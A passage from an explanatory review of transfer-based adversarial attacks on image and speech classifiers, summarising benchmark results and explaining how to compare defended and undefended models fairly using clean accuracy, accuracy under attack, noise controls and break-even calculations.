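Here fₗ is the response at layer l. The attacker still changes only the pixels, not the internal layers directly. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks that alter those layers directly mostly fail to transfer.

Zhao and colleagues tried attacking several layers of ResNet-50 and found that a middle layer always worked best and the last worked much worse. Changing all the features equally is wasteful, because the network's output depends on only some of them. FIA gives each feature a weight, which it estimates by averaging gradients over many randomly masked copies of the image. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FIA fooled DenseNet-121 on 97.5% of images, compared with 79.6% for PGD and 61.8% for AA, an early feature attack without such weights.

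### Several surrogates, or a modified one

An attack that fools several surrogates at once is less likely to rely on the quirks of any of them. Dong and colleagues add up the raw scores, or logits, that K surrogates give to each class, and attack the combined scores as if they came from one network:

l(x) = w₁ l₁(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" describes an attack, MI-FGSM, that was run on three networks together and tested on a fourth, Inception-v3. When the attack averaged the three networks' logits, it fooled Inception-v3 on 87.9% of images, against 53.6% to 69.8% when it used only one of the three. Averaging probabilities or losses instead worked slightly less well. Attacks of this kind won both the untargeted and the targeted contest at the 2017 NIPS conference.

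Modifying a single surrogate can also make attacks transfer better. The SGM attack sends more of the gradient through a ResNet's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The IAA attack tunes the strength of these connections and smooths the network's arithmetic. A surrogate can produce effective attacks even if it classifies poorly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the surrogate's accuracy on the clean test images fell to 34.9%, yet attacks made on it fooled DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time.

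### Trained generators

A generator is a separate network that takes a picture and outputs changes to it. The attacker trains it on a large set of pictures to produce changes that make a fixed surrogate classifier fail. Once trained, it needs only one pass per picture, and the attacker clips its output to the budget.

Generators were the most successful family in Zhao and colleagues' tests. One of them, CDA, fooled a vision transformer (ViT), whose design differs greatly from that of the ResNet surrogate, on 82.1% of images, compared with 21.2% for PGD. But these attacks are easy to notice. Every classifier except ViT labelled almost all the pictures altered by CDA as "harp", and ten graduate students who compared pairs of altered pictures rated the generators' output worst in quality.

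Attacks such as CDA, which make smooth patterns, also defeat different defences from PGD. Against DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, PGD succeeded 13.1% of the time and CDA 62.0%. Against NRP, a purifier trained on smoother patterns, PGD succeeded 78.9% of the time and CDA 3.9%.

### Success rates in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the broadest comparison of these attacks. It tests more than a hundred of them on 1,000 pictures. Most of the untargeted attacks use the same settings as the earlier dog example, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The targets are three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Most of the attacks outside the gradient-based family build on MI-FGSM.

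This selection shows the percentage of pictures that each network got wrong, including any that it would have got wrong unaltered:

| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 15.8 |
| I-FGSM | Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
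| Variance tuning | Nearby gradients | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 22.9 |
| GRA | Nearby gradients | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 41.3 |
| DI | Random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 19.9 |
| BFA | Features | 98.4 | 94.1 | 52.7 | 44.6 | 26.0 |
| LTP | Generator | 99.6 | 99.8 | 53.5 | 41.1 | 26.0 |
| OPS | Random operations | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 88.9 |

An attack's success on the surrogate barely predicts how well it transfers. Every iterated attack in the table fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, at least 97% of the time, but their success rates on ViT range from 7.5% to 90.6%. GRA's success rate is about two points lower than I-FGSM's on the surrogate but 48 points higher on VGG-16. ViT is harder to fool than VGG-16 in every row, which fits the finding that attacks transfer better between similar designs.

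The adversarially trained network gets about 40% of the pictures wrong whether the attack is weak or fairly strong, probably because it already misclassified most of those pictures before any attack. The exception is OPS, which applies random operations and random perturbations while computing the gradient and does far better than the other attacks on both defences in the table.

The benchmark's average success rates include the surrogate, which raises them. I-FGSM averages 27.7% over all thirteen networks but 21.7% without the surrogate. The increase is larger for ensembles. The basic ensemble attack, which uses four convolutional networks as surrogates, averages 66.8% over all thirteen networks but 52.2% over the nine it did not use. On ViT it reaches 32.2%, about twice the rate of MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, though several single-surrogate attacks do better.

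Success rates for the same attack also differ between benchmarks. FIA, the feature attack, fooled ViT 12.6% of the time in this benchmark and 61.8% in the one by Zhao and colleagues, although both used a ResNet-50 surrogate and the same budget. Zhao and colleagues ran it for 50 steps instead of ten. The networks' exact weights may also matter, since Wang and colleagues note that recent versions of the standard ResNets, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust. They also recommend saving the altered pictures as ordinary image files before testing them, because some studies test fractional pixel values that an image file cannot store.

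### Targeted success

Targeted attacks do much worse, even though the benchmark gives them 300 steps instead of ten. Some attacks appear in both parts of it, so their rates can be compared directly. Each cell gives the untargeted rate first and the targeted rate second, in percent:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoWA (warps the picture) | 98.7 / 20.7 | 59.8 / 7.2 | 50.5 / 0.1 | 41.3 / 0.1 |
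| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 96.8 / 27.2 | 54.3 / 4.4 | 44.8 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 0.1 |
| L2T (learns the transformations) | 95.1 / 80.5 | 63.2 / 41.5 | 48.6 / 0.2 | 42.1 / 2.9 |

Targeted attacks transfer less often, and their stricter success condition may not be the only reason. Zhao and colleagues argue that untargeted success depends mainly on how sensitive the target model is to small changes, while a targeted attack has to build a representation of the chosen class that the target model recognises. This takes more steps and a suitable loss. The usual cross-entropy loss can improve little once the surrogate gives the chosen label a probability close to the maximum of 1. The logit attack instead raises the label's raw score, which has no upper limit.

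*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that the logit attack, combined with momentum, DI and TI, succeeds more often when run for more steps. Between the most favourable pair of networks, success rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. Between the least favourable pair, it rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. Extra steps do not help much without variety in the inputs. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), 400 steps of plain I-FGSM with the logit loss on ResNet-50 made Inception-v3 assign the chosen label to only 0.1% of images. The success rate was 1.5% with DI and 5.8% with Admix.

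Most targeted attacks have success rates close to zero against four of the benchmark's five defences. The exception is HGD, a network trained to remove adversarial changes from a picture, against which L2T succeeds 86.8% of the time. For the adversarially trained network, untargeted rates are higher than targeted ones partly because its ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks in an untargeted test but hardly ever match the attacker's label. The fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues suggest another reason. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 can add faint patterns that ordinary networks associate with the chosen class, but adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such patterns, and the noise DiffPure adds may obscure them.

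OPS is again an exception, because its targeted success is higher on the adversarially trained network (45.2%) and DiffPure (39.1%) than on undefended VGG-16 (19.7%). No other attack in the benchmark shows this pattern, and Wang and colleagues themselves write that all the transformation attacks have limited effect on defences when targeted. Without a replication, the OPS figures are weak evidence that targeted attacks can get past adversarial training or DiffPure.

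### Comparing DI fairly with its successors

A re-evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, which the German security research centre CISPA lists under 2025, found that DI, an attack from 2018, had not fallen well behind newer attacks, even though papers introducing new attacks usually report that they beat older ones. They sorted 23 attacks into five families, tested them against 11 defences, and reduced each attack to its core technique before comparing it with others in its family. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all four of their convolutional networks classified correctly.

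Two evaluation practices had hidden DI's strength. Some papers did not compare a new attack with the most similar existing one. For example, the paper that introduced TI never tested it directly against DI, although both transform the input. Other papers compared attacks that used different amounts of computation. SI, variance tuning and Admix average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step, but they were compared with versions of DI and TI that used only one copy.

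Variance tuning appeared to improve on DI, an older attack, only because it used more copies. In attacks from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded 68.62% of the time, compared with 65.38% for DI with one copy. When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded 76.46% of the time.

With five copies each and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attacks compared as follows. The diversity column gives the average change that each transformation causes in the raw score of the top label, and the others give success rates in percent:

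| Attack | Diversity | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 0.23 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 16.1 |
| TI | 0.0017 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 16.1 |
| SI | 0.00039 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 | 14.6 |
| Variance tuning | 0.000091 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 19.1 |
| Admix | −0.035 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 | 14.1 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's lead to its greater diversity. Diversity explains which attacks transfer best and worst to the undefended networks, but not the order in between, since variance tuning has less diversity than SI and transfers better to all four targets. DI also leads by only one percentage point on ViT, and variance tuning does better than DI against DiffPure.

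The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the same effect of unequal numbers of copies. Admix fools VGG-16 79.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for single-copy DI. DEM, a version of DI that averages over several resized copies, reaches 93.1%. DEM also varies the resizing more widely, so the extra copies may not account for the whole gain. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, an earlier benchmark of more than 30 attacks, warned that unfair comparisons had left the value of some methods unclear.

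The result for DI covers four successors that appeared between 2019 and 2021. Several later transformation attacks, including L2T and OPS, beat even DEM in the 2026 benchmark. The benchmark does not report how much computation each attack used, so some of their advantage over DEM may again come from computing more gradients.

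## Why report the accuracy of an undefended model?

If a team reports that its defended model still classifies 60% of images correctly under attack, the defence may have withstood a strong attack, or the attack may have been too weak to do much damage to any model. The accuracy of a comparable undefended model on the same images helps to tell these cases apart. It also shows how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

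### The four cells

A full comparison needs four accuracies, one for each model with and without the attack. In this constructed example, both models classify the same test images and the attack has the same budget against both:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 95% | 10% |
| Defended model | 88% | 60% |

Four useful quantities follow from the table:

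- The undefended drop is what the attack takes from the undefended model: 95 − 10 = 85 percentage points.
- The clean cost is the accuracy that the defence gives up on unaltered images: 95 − 88 = 7 points.
- The gain under attack is 60 − 10 = 50 points.
- The recovered share is the gain divided by the undefended drop: 50/85, or 59%.

The other 41% of the drop has two sources. The attack lowers the defended model's accuracy by 28 points (88 − 60), and the defence itself lowers clean accuracy by 7 points. Together with the 50 points recovered, these make up the full 85-point drop. Even if the attack had no effect on the defended model, the recovered share would be only 78/85, or 92%.

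Comparing the two drops, 85 points without the defence and 28 with it, overstates the benefit of the defence. The difference of 57 points is the gain in accuracy under attack plus the loss in clean accuracy, so the comparison counts that loss as a benefit. A useless model that calls every picture a dog would have a drop of zero, because it scores 10% on a balanced set of ten classes with or without an attack.

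The gain is also a net figure. The defended model gets 60 of every 100 attacked images right and the undefended one gets 10 right, but those 10 need not be among the 60. The defence may have fixed 50 errors and introduced none, or fixed 60 and introduced 10. Telling which happened requires the results for individual images.

### If a cell is missing

Without the undefended model's accuracy under attack, we cannot calculate the gain. If that accuracy were 65% instead of 10%, the defended model would be worse than the undefended one in both columns, even though its own figures would be the same.

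Without the undefended model's clean accuracy, we can't tell how much clean accuracy the defence gives up for its 50-point gain under attack. We also can't tell how far the attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy, because a model that scores 10% under attack may have been inaccurate before it.

The defended model's clean accuracy matters just as much. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues tell researchers always to report it, since a defence that badly damages ordinary performance may be of little use. If the defended model in the example scored 61% on clean images, the attack would barely reduce its accuracy, but the defence would have reduced clean accuracy by 34 points.

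If the missing cell is the defended model's accuracy under attack, only the cost is known.

A reported accuracy can also be uninformative. Some researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, test only on images that every model classifies correctly before the attack. The defended and undefended models then both have 100% clean accuracy by construction, so any loss of clean accuracy from the defence has to be measured on the full test set.

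### When does the defence pay?

The defence in the example helps on attacked inputs and hurts on all the others, so its value depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of inputs is attacked, the defended model gives more correct answers overall when

p · gain > (1 − p) · clean cost

Solving for p gives the break-even share:

p > clean cost / (clean cost + gain) = 7/57, or about 12%

If attackers alter 100 of 1,000 inputs, the undefended model gets 865 right and the defended model gets 852 right. If they alter 200, the figures are 780 and 824.

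This calculation assumes that all errors cost the same, which is often false. Suppose an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary error. The break-even share becomes

p > clean cost / (clean cost + k · gain)

A malware filter might have a k of 10, because a malicious file that gets through does more harm than a false alarm. The defence is then worth using once 1.4% of inputs are attacked. With a k of 0.1, the threshold is 58%. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm.

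The calculation also treats every attacked input as a separate event, but a real attacker may only need to succeed once. In the example, an attacked input defeats the defended model 40% of the time and the undefended one 90% of the time, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the attacker can make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92% against the defended model and almost 100% against the undefended one, so the difference shrinks to about 8 points.

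The gain applies only to the attack in the table. If an adaptive attack lowered the defended model's accuracy to 20% and the undefended model's stayed at 10%, the gain would be 10 points and the break-even share 41%. If the defended model's accuracy fell below 10%, it would be less accurate overall than the undefended model, whatever share of inputs were attacked.

### MP3 compression against the Kenansville attack

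A speech-recognition test shows how much the undefended row can change the conclusion about a defence. The results come from Armory, an open-source testbed for adversarial defences from Two Six Labs. The system tested, DeepSpeech 2, transcribes audiobook recordings. Its score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 1 if the system adds enough words.

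The attack comes from Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear “No Evil”, See “Kenansville”*. They named it after Kenansville, a town in Florida, because one system transcribed an altered recording of "no evil" as the town's name. The attack splits a recording into its component frequencies, discards the weakest ones and puts the rest back together. People can still follow the speech, but recognition systems often rely on the missing parts.

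Abdullah and colleagues chose how much to discard by sending each recording to a recogniser up to about 15 times. Armory instead fixes the signal-to-noise ratio at 20 decibels (dB), so the recording has about 100 times the power of the change. A higher ratio means a weaker attack. The configuration for the undefended run labels the attack "white", for white-box. This is misleading because removing a fixed amount of sound requires no gradients, queries or correct transcript. It also requires no surrogate, so it is not a transfer attack, but the four-cell comparison works in the same way.

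The defence is MP3 compression, according to Armory's *Scenarios*, which describes the tests. Compressing a recording before transcription is supposed to discard changes too faint for people to hear. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives these word error rates for 1,000 recordings at 20 dB:

| | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended system | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| With MP3 compression | 0.13 | 0.36 |

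The defended system is less accurate than the undefended one in both columns, by 0.03 on clean recordings and 0.09 on attacked ones, so the defence would not be worthwhile whatever share of recordings were attacked. A reader who saw only the defended row might think the defence partly worked, since the system still transcribes most words correctly under attack.

The results for a weaker attack, at 40 dB, are even easier to misread. The undefended system's error rate stays at 0.10, so there was no damage for the compression to prevent. Without that figure, the defended system's constant error rate of 0.13 could suggest that the compression had blocked the attack completely. The recovered share is undefined because the undefended error rate did not rise. At 30 dB, the undefended error rate rises by only 0.01, and the recovered share is −600%. A ratio with such a small denominator depends mostly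 on rounding, so the four original error rates are more informative.

*Perceptual-based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2021) reports a similar comparison on Armory's DeepSpeech model. It adds a better defence, a neural network trained to remove noise from speech. The word error rates are in percent:

| Attack | Undefended | MP3 | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
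| None | 9.92 | 13.08 | 10.03 |
| 30 dB | 11.35 | 17.08 | 10.82 |
| 20 dB | 27.69 | 36.22 | 19.93 |
| 10 dB | 83.38 | 85.19 | 71.31 |

MP3 compression is worse than no defence at every strength. One likely reason is that the attack works by removing faint sounds, and compression removes more of them.

The denoiser lowers accuracy on clean recordings by only 0.11 points. On recordings attacked at 20 dB, it raises accuracy by 7.76 points, which is 44% of what the attack took away, so it improves overall accuracy once more than about 1.4% of recordings are attacked. At 30 dB it raises accuracy by only 0.53 points, and more than 17% of recordings must be attacked before it helps overall. These figures apply only to the Kenansville attack, since the researchers left white-box attacks for future work.

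Compression may do better against other attacks. *Scenarios* and the audio results both include PGD, which follows the recogniser's gradient. In one test, the attacker tried to reverse the meaning of a sentence, such as by changing "he is a good person" to "he is a bad person". Changing a word or two hardly affects the word error rate, so Armory measured how often the transcript agreed in meaning with the original sentence. At 40 dB, the attack reduced agreement from 95% to 43% for the undefended system and from 93% to 66% for the defended one. The defence therefore lowered agreement by 2 points without an attack and raised it by 23 points under attack, which gives a break-even share of 8%. At 20 dB, the gain under attack was only 1 point. Each test used just 100 recordings, but the 40 dB result shows that a defence that fails against one attack on one measure can help against another attack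 on a different measure.

*Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs* examines compression by neural networks under gradient-based attacks. Coarse compression suppresses the attacker's changes but damages the speech, while fine compression preserves both the changes and the speech. Changing the strength of the compression therefore changes the accuracy lost on clean speech and the accuracy gained under attack together.

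### The same comparison for images and video

Armory also tests compression on images and video. The figures below are accuracies in percent, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under attack second. The costs and gains are in percentage points:

| Task and attack | Undefended | Defended | Clean cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead photographs, small changes | 93 / 6 | 92 / 40 | 1 | 34 |
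| Overhead photographs, visible patch | 93 / 23 | 92 / 21 | 1 | −2 |
| Satellite images, patch on 5% of the area | 58.3 / 0 | 55.6 / 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Video, small changes (ε = 0.004) | 92 / 0 | 92 / 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Video, larger changes (ε = 0.015) | 92 / 0 | 92 / 23 | 0 | 23 |

Compression removes fine detail, so it unsurprisingly helps more against small changes than against a visible patch. On the satellite images, it lowers accuracy and gives no protection. On video, the gain again depends heavily on the budget.

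Small drops in clean accuracy are measured imprecisely. The photograph accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, so a reported drop of 1 point could be anything from just above 0 to just below 2. The break-even share for small changes to the photographs is about 3%, but because of rounding alone, the true value could be anywhere from close to 0% to nearly 6%. The video accuracies come from only 100 clips, so a measured drop of zero does not rule out a real drop of a few points.

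### Three jobs for an undefended model

In the test on overhead photographs, Armory built the attacks on the undefended model and then tested the defended model on the altered photographs. The undefended model was therefore both the surrogate and the baseline for comparison. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 6%, which also confirmed that the attack on small details worked. There are good reasons to use a separate model for each of these purposes.

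The natural choice for the comparison row is the model that people would use if they did not adopt the defence. Its clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both matter, and a poor choice of model can make almost any defence look good.

The source model for a transfer attack has to resemble the target, but Zhao and colleagues found that it need not be a good classifier. When a defence adds layers to an undefended baseline, Carlini and colleagues recommend using that baseline as the source. The added layers may make the target's gradients useless, while the baseline's gradients still lead to strong adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying an adversarially trained model as the source, or attacking several models at once.

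An undefended model can also show whether an attack works at all. HEART, a library for testing models against attacks, uses the term "attack failure" for an attack that runs to the end but performs below its potential, for example because it took too few steps. If such an attack does not harm a defended model, the defence may not be the reason. Carlini and colleagues advise removing the parts of a defended model that are meant to provide security, keeping any other changes, and attacking what remains. If this model still seems robust, the other changes are probably interfering with the attack. Attacking the ordinary model from the comparison row cannot reveal this, because that model lacks those changes.

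If the undefended model is also the surrogate, it faces a white-box attack while the defended model faces only a transfer attack, so a gap in accuracy may not come from the defence. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM images built on ResNet-50 left that network with an accuracy of 0.4% and VGG-16 with 63.5%. Subtracting one from the other gives VGG-16 a "gain" of 63 points, although it has no defence.

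## What does the drop in an undefended model's accuracy show?

A drop in an undefended model's accuracy under attack shows that this model makes mistakes on these altered images at this budget. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) attacked an ordinary ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with images built on TRADES, an adversarially trained network. At a budget of 8/255, I-FGSM lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 92.6% to 70.3%, a drop of 22.3 percentage points. The attack therefore caused new errors on at least 22.3% of the test images. The true share may be higher, because altered images sometimes correct earlier mistakes, and the drop equals the new errors minus these corrections.

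The drop does not show how low the accuracy could go, or what it would be at another perturbation budget. It also does not show whether the attack exploited a weakness of the network or just damaged the image.

### The worst case

Dong and colleagues attacked the same ResNet-56 with its own gradients too. All of these accuracies are at 8/255:

| Attack | Transferred from TRADES | White-box |
|---|---|---|
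| FGSM | 72.9% | 21.6% |
| I-FGSM | 70.3% | 0.0% |

Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The undefended network is fairly accurate under the transfer attacks, yet every test image can be changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Accuracy under a white-box attack can also be higher than the worst case, since FGSM left 21.6% of the images correctly classified and I-FGSM left none.

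A large drop is therefore more informative than a small one. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a vision transformer, ViT, misclassified only 7.5% of the I-FGSM images built on ResNet-50. When the attacker used ViT itself as the surrogate, an attack called VDC fooled it on every image at the same budget. The low error rate came from a poor match between the attack and the target, not from robustness in ViT.

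### Random noise of equal size

Any change to a picture can cause some errors, even if nobody designed it to mislead. To measure this effect, a researcher can add random noise of the same size as the attack and test the model again. The harm beyond ordinary noise is then

excess harm = accuracy under noise − accuracy under attack

Suppose a model gets 95% of clean images right, 91% with random noise as large as the attack's perturbation, and 40% under attack. Of the 55-point drop under attack, 4 points come from the size of the perturbation and the other 51 from its particular pattern.

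The noise has to be comparable in size to the attack's changes. One option is to move every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, choosing the direction at random. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to +ε has the same maximum, but its mean squared change is a third as large, so it makes the attack look better by comparison. Iterated attacks often change pixel values by less than ε, so it also helps to match the mean squared change that the attack made.

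We should usually expect noise to do little damage at small budgets. In the linear calculation earlier, its effects on different pixels mostly cancelled out, and it was nearly harmless in the first MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues. But noise that is independent at each pixel is a mild distortion, and a smooth pattern across the whole picture can do more damage at the same budget. If an attack makes such a pattern, we would wrongly attribute all of the extra damage to its choice of direction when we compared it with noise. Random patterns with a similar texture would be a better control for these attacks.

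*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that high success rates at the common budget of 16/255 may reflect distortion more than any weakness the models share. It does not report accuracy under random noise, which would test this directly, so the nearest substitute is its result for plain PGD. With an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget, PGD fooled three other undefended networks on an average of only 6.2% of images. OPS, the most successful attack in the comparison, reached 71.9%. OPS may use more of the budget than PGD does, but changes of up to 16/255 clearly don't cause that many errors by themselves.

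The choice of surrogate matters just as much. PGD run on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled the same three undefended networks on 78% of images. The attack and the budget were the same, so the gain must come mainly from a different pattern of changes to the images. *Shared Vulnerabilities* treats this result as a sign that the test at 16/255 is too permissive, but it could equally mean that the adversarially trained surrogate found weaknesses that the other networks do share.

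The drop could mean that the attack damaged the picture or that the models share a weakness, and these two readings are hard to separate. The pixels that adversarially trained networks are sensitive to lie mostly on the object in the picture, so an attack on such a network may weaken features that people also use, which fits either reading. If people also found the altered objects harder to recognise, that would favour the view that the attack damaged the picture.

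### Accuracy at several budgets

Measuring the drop at one budget gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against budget, and Dong and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve. For each image, they search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The accuracy at any budget is the share of images that need a larger budget.

A useful summary of the curve is the budget at which the model gets half the images wrong. For the undefended ResNet-56, this was 0.002 of the brightness range under white-box I-FGSM. That is about half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. Under I-FGSM transferred from TRADES, the budget was 0.049, or about 12 steps.

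The curves of two models can cross, so the choice of budget can decide which one looks better. Dong and colleagues also tested PGD-AT, a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, on images transferred from TRADES:

| | Undefended ResNet-56 | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.6% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 70.3% | 70.2% |
| Budget at which half the images are wrong | 0.049 | 0.055 |

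The undefended network starts 5.3 points ahead, but its lead shrinks to 0.1 points by 8/255. At 13/255, which is 0.051 of the range, its accuracy is below 50% while PGD-AT's is still above 50%. White-box attacks can also reverse the ranking of two models. TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

Plotting accuracy under noise on the same graph would help to explain the drop. If accuracy under attack falls steeply at budgets where noise has almost no effect, distortion is not a plausible cause. If the two curves fall together, the attack may be doing little more than noise would.

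### Small budgets and targeted attacks

To reduce the role of distortion, *Shared Vulnerabilities* proposes stricter tests. The main one lowers the budget from 16/255 to 4/255. Another keeps 16/255 but requires the attacker's chosen label. The researchers ran seven attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 and tested the results on three undefended networks, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, with 500 images that every network had classified correctly. This selection gives the average transfer success in percent, and the last column gives the targeted success on the surrogate itself:

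| Attack | Main idea | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Repeated steps | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| MEF | Nearby gradients | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 61.8 |
| AWT | Adjusts the surrogate | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| BFA | Features | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 27.0 |
| OPS | Random operations | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 100.0 |

The success rate of OPS falls from 71.9% to 14.3% when the budget is cut from 16/255 to 4/255. The reported rate therefore depends heavily on the budget, but the drop does not show that the lost 57.6 points came from distortion. In the linear calculation, the effects of an attack and of noise both shrink in proportion to ε, so an attack that relied entirely on a shared weakness would also succeed less often at 4/255. The successes that remain at the smaller budget are more convincing than those at the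 larger one.

Targeted success is better evidence of an adversarial direction than a drop in accuracy, because random damage to a photograph will rarely produce one particular label out of 999 wrong ones. OPS produced the chosen label for an average of 11.7% of images, ranging from 4.4% on Swin-B to 20.2% on ConvNeXt-B, which is far more than chance would explain.

The failure of a targeted attack is much harder to interpret. AWT produced the chosen label for only 13.6% of images on its own surrogate and for none on the other networks, so it had mostly failed before transfer was tested. The listed settings allow ten steps, compared with 300 for targeted attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, so some attacks may have needed more. PGD is a clearer case because it succeeded on the surrogate 99.4% of the time but never transferred. When the researchers combined a chosen label with the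 4/255 budget, even OPS had an average success rate of only 0.3%, and they do not recommend such a severe test as the main one.

### Existing errors

Many success rates, including those in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, include images that the model already got wrong before the attack, even though the attack did not cause those errors. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues use a success rate that includes only images the model classified correctly before the attack.

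The choice can reverse a comparison. Dong and colleagues tested a network called Convex, whose training is meant to provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness. It gets only 66.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, and 56.7% after I-FGSM transferred from TRADES at 8/255. If the attack corrected none of the earlier mistakes, the two ways of counting give these error rates:

| | Errors among all images | Errors among images that were right before |
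|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 29.7% | 24.1% |
| Convex | 43.3% | 14.5% |

The attack does better against Convex by the first measure but better against the undefended network by the second, because most of Convex's errors were there before the attack.

The same problem may explain why the adversarially trained network in the 2026 benchmark gets about 40% of images wrong under weak and stronger attacks alike. Suppose the network already gets a share c of the clean images wrong, and the attack corrects none of these mistakes. If A is the share wrong after the attack, the attack's success on the other images is

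s = (A − c) / (1 − c)

Wang and colleagues do not report this network's clean accuracy on their images, so c is unknown. The lowest untargeted rate of any attack against it is 38.4%, which suggests that c is not much higher than that. The table shows the effect of two possible values of c. The DRA attack first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better fit the distribution of real images.

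| Attack | Reported rate | s if c = 30% | s if c = 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Variance tuning | 41.9% | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 44.1% | 36.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 58.3% | 52.9% |

When c is 38%, variance tuning is more than twice as successful as I-FGSM, although their reported rates are almost equal. The results for OPS and DRA remain strong under either correction, so transfer attacks can succeed against this network.

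Errors that the network already makes on clean images are the most likely explanation for the rates near 40%. But it may instead classify most clean images correctly and be confused equally by any change of 16/255. Its accuracy on clean images would show which explanation is right, and its accuracy under noise would show whether distortion contributes. *Shared Vulnerabilities* gives some support to the first explanation. It tested a different adversarially trained ResNet-50 only on images that the network had classified correctly. At 4/255, seven attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it on 0.4% to 2.2% of those images. The smaller budget must account for part of the difference from 40%.

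### The clean-correct subset

Researchers can remove existing errors from a comparison by testing only on images that every model gets right before the attack. All the models are then tested on the same images. If each model is tested on the images it gets right itself, as in the success rate of Dong and colleagues, a difference between two rates may partly reflect a difference in the images.

Testing only on the subset of images that every model classifies correctly leaves out difficult images. Suppose an undefended model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and a defended one gets 650. Both are right on between 550 and 650 images, so the subset excludes at least 250 that the undefended model classifies correctly. Adding another model can shrink the subset but not enlarge it. The remaining images are probably easier than average, so the undefended model may lose less accuracy on them than on the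 full test set.

Researchers also have to apply the rule to every system they compare. In the purification experiments in *Shared Vulnerabilities*, the undefended classifier gets 100% of the clean images right, so the images seem to have been chosen from those it classifies correctly. Its accuracy on them falls to 95.2% with DiffPure in front of it and to 87.0% with a simple averaging filter. PGD built on the undefended classifier succeeds against DiffPure 6.0% of the time, but up to 4.8 percentage points of this could be errors that also occur on the clean images.

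### Dividing by the white-box rate

A transfer attack may have a low success rate because it suits the target badly, or because the target resists even attacks that use its own gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tries to allow for the second possibility with a normalised transfer rate:

normalised rate = transfer success on the target / white-box success on the target

In one case, both networks had been adversarially trained. PGD run on Swin-B at a budget of 4/255 fooled ViT-B on 13.6% of the images, while PGD run on ViT-B itself fooled it on 42.0%. The normalised rate is 13.6/42.0 = 0.32, so the transfer attack succeeded about a third as often as the white-box one.

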